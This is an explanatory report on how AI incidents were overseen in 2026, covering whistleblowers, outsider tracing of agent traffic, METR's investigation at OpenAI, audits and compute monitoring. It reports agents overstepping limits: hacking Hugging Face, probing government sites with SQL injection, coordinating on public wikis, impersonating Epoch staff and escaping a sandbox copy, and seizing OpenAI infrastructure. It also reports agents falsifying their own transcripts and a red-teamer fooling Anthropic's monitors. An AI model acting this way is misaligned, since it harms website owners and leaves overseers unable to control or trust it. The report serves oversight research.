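In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its commitment to place outside auditors inside the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The commentator Zvi, who sympathises with the researchers, argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules would be a better test.

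Anthropic set out a rule of this kind in October, when it announced that METR's staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except in a few categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of models). Anthropic's researchers at least know what they can share, but the exception covers part of the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers most. Under such a rule, if a company chose a design that made its models' reasoning unreadable, its staff could not explain that choice to METR.

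### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any incident report. His post on X warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade" drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had been a turning point for him, so an outside investigation of another company helped prompt him to speak.

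Coxon's warning gave overseers little to check, because he offered a judgement about where the technology was heading and did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular event. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it doesn't show that their forecast is right. A person who resigns also stops seeing what happens inside the company, so what they know soon goes out of date.

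Still, the political effect was large. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay published on September 12, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, but that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

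In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The letter listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention, not among its minimum demands.

Staff can also speak out as a group without leaving. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier labs. Overseers can learn from such a petition how widespread a worry is, but it gives no more detail about any one company than Coxon's post did.

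### Evidence from thirty earlier cases

There have been too few AI whistleblowers to study statistically, so Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at other industries. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic sources, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

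| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Every unclear case counts as a no in the lower figure and as a yes in the higher one.

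Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year would be slow for frontier AI, where only 46 days passed between the first known sighting of the agents' behaviour and the break-in at Hugging Face.

The study probably understates the importance of money. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the others had little reason to expect a reward. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Two American financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), already pay 10% to 30%. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked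 nearly $2 million. A reward scheme for frontier AI would therefore need much larger penalties than California's. Beri and Baker also argue that penalties should exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

As Beri and Baker acknowledge, famous cases usually involve a well-known person, so anonymous reports are less likely to appear on the lists. The low figure for anonymity therefore doesn't mean that few whistleblowers want it. Two of the four people who did get anonymity later lost it. Beri and Baker recommend allowing anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website.

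The same problem could distort the retaliation figure in the other direction. Suppose that only 20% of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation, but that those who do are six times as likely to become well known. The share among well-known cases would then be

(0.20 × 6) ÷ (0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.60,

which is within the range the study found. These numbers are invented, but they show that the true rate for ordinary whistleblowers could be far lower than 57%. The small sample adds more uncertainty. Even if the lists were perfectly representative, chance alone could move a figure of 57% by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

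The study also can't show what makes people speak up, because everyone in the sample did. At least 40% of them had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. Measuring how much these fears matter would require comparing whistleblowers with colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some information about such colleagues but found it too patchy to release. Their finding on moral motives is better supported, since a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

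### Secrets, mistakes and trust

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A rival that learned how a new architecture worked could save itself a lot of research. A leak could also make AI less safe, because a report that one company had gained an advantage from a model that people can't monitor could encourage others to copy the design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to The Information's story by warning against an industry-wide race to build such models.

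This is a strong argument against telling journalists about architectures, but a weak one against telling officials, who don't build competing models. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general and federal authorities. The EU directive goes further and shields a whistleblower from liability for revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose a breach. A government office can leak too, so it would need better security than a shared inbox provides. Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers' identities with dedicated cybersecurity measures.

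Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees one alarming transcript from a hacking test may not know that the test was designed to produce it. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters much less than the number that lead to penalties. If false tips often led to penalties, companies would expect to be penalized whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. A whistleblower office therefore needs enough skilled people to reject bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and estimates of the staff who sort them range from 30 to 50, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. Frontier AI is a far smaller industry, but its tips would take longer to check.

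The effect on trust inside a company is harder to assess. If engineers think a colleague may report them, they may write less down, and managers may tell fewer people about a problem. OpenAI made a similar point in its statement about the three researchers, saying its work requires "a high degree of trust". Such secrecy would harm overseers as well as the company, because investigators rely on candid internal messages.

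But silence also damages trust, and staff who see colleagues dismissed without a clear explanation have their own reasons to write less down. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, but remaining staff can still draw their own conclusions.

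The law can sometimes make companies more open with their own staff. LawAI points out that an employee who believes the company has failed to report an incident may go to the attorney general. A developer that has already reported it can avoid an unnecessary complaint by telling its employees.

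## What outsiders can detect on their own

An agent that reaches the internet leaves traces on machines its developer doesn't control. Website owners and researchers can read these traces without the developer's permission and without an employee risking their job to report them. Outsiders found a lot this way in 2026, but they often struggled to identify whose agents had left the traces.

### What a victim's logs show

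A web server normally records when each request arrived, which internet address it came from, what it asked for and how the server responded. A victim can often use these records to reconstruct what an intruder tried and obtained, as Hugging Face did before anyone knew whose agents had broken in.

The address identifies a machine, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to many customers. The victim can't see which customer was using the machine, which model was running or what task the model had.

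In several of the 2026 cases, the agents also sent requests through third-party services. These included urlquery.net, a free security service that opens a web address and reports what it finds, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. When a site is visited this way, its logs would mostly show the service's address. But both services keep public records, and researchers found the agents by reading those records.

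### The attempt on the Education Department

On June 17, 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests through Arquivo.pt to a US Education Department site that holds civil rights data on schools. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research lab Transluce, reconstructs what happened. The agents first tried odd values where the site expected a state's number. Within 40 seconds they tried an SQL injection, which hides a database command inside an ordinary request. They added a condition that is always true, which can make a badly protected database return everything it holds, but the attempt failed.

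The researchers then worked out that the agents were probably trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a public set of web research problems from Google. The requests were for figures on school counsellors and race-related bullying in four particular states in the 2017–18 school year, which matches a question in the set. So nobody seems to have asked the agents to hack anything.

More than 10,000 of the requests, or roughly 5%, carried a label beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those used the search terms that the benchmark question required. The label suggests that the requests came from OpenAI, but anyone could have added it, and anyone can run a public benchmark. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce described the agents as appearing to come from OpenAI, and that OpenAI said it was reviewing the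 findings.

Transluce told the department about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after it happened. The department found no effect on its website or databases, and there is no public sign that it had noticed the probe before then.

Library and Archives Canada received 899 similar requests on two days in May and June, 13 of them carrying attack code. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Their methods resembled those of known OpenAI agents, but Cable and colleagues were more cautious in this case and did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. That seems right, since agents from different developers may well find the same tricks when a website refuses them.

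### Tracing the wiki agents to OpenAI

The best-documented case of outsiders tracing agent activity to an AI developer involves an almost abandoned German-language wiki. In May and June 2026, agents used it to share answers during timed research tasks, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts and combines several kinds of evidence about where they came from.

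| Clue | What the investigators found | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Agents called themselves things like "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose a name |
| Cloud addresses | 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses | Azure has many other customers |
| OpenAI's published list of addresses | ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually opened a page within minutes of an edit | Outside customers use OpenAI's models too |
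| Registered address blocks | Visitors with addresses registered to OpenAI read the pages | Reading a page doesn't show who wrote it |
| Scale | More than 3,700 agent names over six weeks | A rich customer could have paid for this |

Together these make a strong case, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

The wiki's logs also contained evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew. Visitors from OpenAI's registered addresses first appeared on June 21, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. If the investigators are right that these visitors were employees, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were coordinating on the public internet six days before the on-call team advised letting the hacking test continue. The logs can't show whether these employees ever spoke to the on-call team. OpenAI's and METR's August reports on the Hugging Face incident did not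 explicitly mention the wiki, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report in early September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Once OpenAI had confirmed one group of agents, researchers could compare others with it. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) examined about 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade statistics service. Forty minutes after one burst of scans, an agent posted the exact web addresses from those scans on another wiki. 45 of the 54 Azure addresses (83%) behind that page and related activity had also edited the German wiki. This overlap is not proof, because cloud companies can reassign addresses, but some of the agents' labels also included "CHATGPT", which makes coincidence a poor explanation.

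*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) links two more attempted hacks, including one on an Australian health agency, to the same agents based on shared targets, tactics and timing. It reports clear signs of agents using the scanning service as early as March 6, and weaker signs from November 2025. That is months before the first message OpenAI has reported on its internal server.

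These searches find only what left a public record. Agents tried to register a urlquery.net account, which would have let them make their scans private, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that six independent investigations had identified 18 to 23 sites where agents communicated, and that the researchers expected to find many more. Outsiders also couldn't read the agents' reasoning. Even with thousands of posts, the wiki investigators couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

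### The agents on Epoch's website

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noticed agents on its website while the agents were still active. On October 20, 2026, about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords and for private records of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Epoch set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.

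Trajectory Labs, an AI research company, had been testing the agents. According to Trajectory's account, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company had asked agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them not to give up. Nobody had told them to hack a website or impersonate anyone. Trajectory discovered what they had done by reading their transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

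The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On October 23 some agents identified the site as a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly. From October 26 Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its site received at least 65,000 more requests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes these as three events and concludes that the agents reached no private data.

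Epoch watched the intruders live and exchanged messages with them, which is about as good a view as a victim can get. Yet it relied on Trajectory to learn that they ran on Gemini, and it has not independently verified this. Epoch knew who was responsible within a day because Trajectory read its transcripts and admitted it. The Education Department waited 100 days for an outsider's informed guess.

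The developer and the operator were also separate in this case. Google built the model, but Trajectory chose the impossible task and ran the agents, so a victim that correctly identified Gemini would still not have known whom to contact.

### Marking agent traffic

GovAI has called for better attribution, and one way to provide it is to make agents identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that would let other parties know when they are dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. An existing web standard could carry such an identifier. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI introduced signatures of this kind for ChatGPT's browsing agent in 2025.

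Signing requests would work well for agents doing what their operators expect. A shop could admit signed agents from companies it trusts, and complain to the right company if one misbehaved. But most of the agents in the 2026 cases were not supposed to be able to do what they did, so their operators had little reason to give them signatures for it. Sending a request through a web archive would also have removed the signature, because the archive makes its own request.

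Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still. The person running the model controls the software that sends its requests, and can leave the signature out. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but they would first have to tell it apart from human traffic, and agents are getting better at passing for human.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two cases from October in which both the model and the operator are unknown. In a third case, volunteers identified models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that had tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. The developers of MiniMax and GLM commonly publish their models' weights, so outsiders who identify one of these models learn little about who was running it.

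A cloud company's records would help in more of these cases. Microsoft should be able to tell which customer was using a given Azure address at a given time, whatever name the agent gave itself. A regulator with the power to request those records could probably have settled the question of the wiki in days. But it would learn nothing from them about agents on privately owned machines or agents that worked entirely through somebody else's service.

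### What outsiders can see of a training run

Outsiders can also use cloud records, among other methods, to watch a model's development before any agent has attacked anyone. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which requires chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented the chips, how many and for how long | Runs on a developer's own chips |
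| Chip sales and inventories | The most compute a company could have | How the company divides it among projects |
| Power use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model or serving users |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment, approximate capacity | Everything about the software |

Cloud providers may be able to detect a little more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can often distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model, and estimate its total compute, without reading the customer's data. But some frontier developers own their data centres, and Google is itself a cloud provider, so there may be no independent company to ask.

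Suppose satellite images and power records suggest that a site holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training typically uses only part of that capacity, say 40%. The site could then perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 140 megawatts. An outsider can't miss a site of that size, but the calculation gives only an upper limit for any one model. The same chips could have trained ten smaller models that month, or answered customers' questions.

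None of this evidence reveals a model's purpose or behavior, and it is even less informative about safety decisions. Satellite images, for example, could not have shown whether OpenAI stopped its hacking test on June 27.

### The 2023 reporting rule and customer checks

For a while the US government asked developers about their training runs. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

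Unlike most of the later incident laws, the order covered plans as well as events. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final.

Other proposals would place duties on companies that supply compute. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose rules like those for banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version for the foreign customers of American cloud companies.

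Such checks give a regulator a second source to compare with a developer's own account. A customer could try to avoid them by splitting its work among several providers or renting through shell companies. The checks would probably be most useful for discovering unknown developers, and would add little about companies regulators already know, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Six layers of verification

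*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) considers how countries could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It combines six largely independent layers of verification in case any single method fails or a government defeats it.

| Layers | Source of evidence | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security features built into AI chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared |
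| 2 and 3 | Separate monitoring devices attached to the chips | Activity that doesn't match the declared work, even if someone has tampered with the chips |
| 4 to 6 | People, for example through whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites, false declarations and instructions to cheat |

Such a system could reveal far more than a satellite. If inspectors had trustworthy records of what the chips processed, they could check whether a developer had run a required safety test while keeping the model confidential. But they would still need people to explain why a manager ignored the result.

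Several layers can still fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has an even chance of missing a violation and that they fail independently. All six would then miss it only 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, of the time. But if inspectors don't know about some chips, those chips have no monitoring devices attached and nobody receives their records. At a secret site, only the three layers that depend on people would remain, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to 0.5³, or 12.5%. Counting chips therefore matters even in a scheme with much better tools.

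Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. They also warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse, since a government could use the same access to spy on companies or concentrate power.

### When models need less compute

All the compute-based methods get weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some later estimates of the halving time are shorter.

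At the slower rate, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The imaginary site above could then train it in 31 hours instead of 29 days. Or a developer could still take 29 days but use only about 4,400 chips and 6 megawatts, at a site that would look like an ordinary data centre from above. After five years, the same 29-day run would need only about 550 chips, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to oversee.

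Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. They might also set it at the wrong level. Kaplan says California's threshold is already too high to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Large data centers will still give outsiders some indication of who is at the frontier, because a company with better algorithms can also use them on more chips. Compute is a much poorer guide to who has a particular dangerous capability, because achieving that capability takes less compute every year. It is no guide once someone has published the weights of a model that has the capability.

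A website's logs record an attempted break-in the same way whether the model behind it took 10²⁶ operations to train or a hundredth of that. But as capable models get cheaper, more people will be able to run agents like the ones that probed the Education Department, and investigators will have more possible operators to rule out.

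## Independent investigators and auditors inside the company

If the developer allows it, an outsider working inside the company can investigate why an agent acted and what staff knew, which victims' logs can't show. According to The Decoder, METR wants anyone investigating a serious incident to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data.

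Without this access, outsiders have to take much of a company's own report on trust. An investigator who has the transcripts can check whether the company's summary is fair. Interviews reveal things nobody wrote down. The training data may show whether the company accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and so whether its planned fix is likely to work.

Investigators can test an explanation of a model's behavior by running the model again. To check its July claim that its models had believed they were in a simulation, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points. When the edits made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The supposed belief therefore explained much less than Anthropic had first thought, though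 someone who had only read the transcript could easily have accepted the July account.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most important use of such access so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. The Indian Express reports that they could read the agents' logs only on the premises and stayed until ten each night.

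For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they relied on OpenAI to find the data they requested.

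The third visit considerably changed the team's understanding. On the first two, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection tends to make the attack look like the agents' main activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for every agent that had used the board. Cotra said the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on its last day. If the investigation had ended on July 31, as first planned, it would probably have got important things wrong.

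The team also checked whether the larger set was complete, which only someone with both sets of records can do. It drew 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that it held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### What the records showed

Early accounts said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. METR found that they had done it mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

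Most of the agents looking for a way to cheat had received an impossible task. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

Agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators therefore need to compare an agent's transcript with a record the agent could not influence, such as the victim's logs. Tamper-proof storage would not solve this, because it would preserve the false entries too.

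The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held the board. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages in any way that mattered.

### Leaving the reading to AI

Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, which is about 65 years of full-time work for one person, or about 22 years for three.

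The team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to catch some errors and expect that others remain.

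Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but isn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had. A cross-check by another company's model, along the lines of October's federal guidance, would reduce this risk.

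### OpenAI's terms

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The on-call team's advice of June 27 to let the test continue therefore fell within the dates but outside the questions. Nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed came from July 7 or later. The agreement also excluded:

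- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes worked
- the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure

These limits kept the team from following up at least one promising lead. An OpenAI researcher told the team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted one another's requests so readily.

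OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over 100 in the private version, and withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The agreement let METR describe its terms and say whether important material was missing, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

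METR received no fee but depends on companies for access. It acknowledges in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

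In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that a company with so much at stake chose both the investigators and what they saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss, said the investigation covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information.

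The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Although no law required it, OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, answered their questions and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had complained about. Cotra still agreed with the critics that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer.

Both sides have a point. The terms allowed a serious investigation of the agents, which corrected the public account of their motive, but ruled out an investigation of OpenAI. METR's report does not explain why the run continued on June 27.

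### Counting incidents at four developers

METR had already used voluntary access on a larger scale for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

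METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists 44 incidents from three sources: public documents such as the reports companies publish with new models, cases companies described privately to METR, and cheating that METR saw in its own tests. METR rated each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection.

The number 44 depends on what companies notice and choose to share, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026, for example, had already happened but wasn't discovered until August. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents, notices 80% of them and shares 75% of those, which makes 24. Another has 100, notices 30% and shares 40% of those, which makes 12. The second developer looks safer because it shares half as many incidents, even though it had two and a half times as many.

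The list is better evidence that certain kinds of misbehaviour occur, and at more than one company. Access also let METR test things that a count could not reveal. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

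### A longer stay at Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms than OpenAI did in August. In September it announced an investigation of its four break-ins that would last eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and include access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Casar asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. METR does not appear to have published any findings by December 5.

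The employee-level access that Anthropic granted six METR staff in October goes further. METR can publish its assessments of incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow, agreed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is the only evaluator with this status. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised to introduce something similar.

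Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's staff would have a similar view of daily work, including decisions that never led to an incident. But a bank can't remove its examiners, who answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

### Audits required by law

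Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual audits, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit also covers the developer's internal controls, the procedures meant to make staff follow the rules. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply, according to DLA Piper (2026).

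The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions, according to Wilson Sonsini. This puts them in a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI, which granted access voluntarily. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft.

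California has so far created rules for auditors without requiring anyone to use them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require any developer to undergo an audit, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

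Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That gives companies a reason to pay for audits, and perhaps to prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy.

In November, Newsom's expert panel recommended requiring independent testing and letting the state license auditors and revoke their licences. Reuters (2026) reported in July that a bipartisan bill in the US House would require security audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits.

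### Who chooses the auditor

Both states try to stop developers from paying for a favorable audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that an auditor in Illinois may have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, which can't depend on the findings. SB 813 has a similar rule about fees. But neither rule stops a developer that dislikes one year's report from hiring a different auditor the next.

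METR takes no fees for such work but still feels this pressure. According to Jefferson Public Radio, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

The November panel therefore suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. An auditor would then have much less to gain from pleasing the developer, even if the developer still paid for the audit. The main difficulty is finding enough qualified auditors. If only two or three organisations can understand a frontier developer's systems, the state will have little choice about whom to send, and those organisations may already have close ties to the company. The state could also assign an auditor that is independent but not very good. I still expect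 state assignment to make auditors more independent than another rule about fees would.

### The accident-board model

When a plane crashes in the United States, a federal agency called the National Transportation Safety Board chooses the investigators and decides what to examine. It can compel people to hand over documents and testify. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write the rules.

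| | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | US transport accident board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigator | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer | The government |
| Who pays | METR's donors; OpenAI supplied computing credits | METR's donors, if its usual policy applies | The developer | Taxpayers |
| Power to get evidence | None | None beyond the agreement | The developer must by law provide what the audit needs | Subpoena |
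| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public | Anthropic can remove only agreed categories | Summary and redacted report | Public report by the board |

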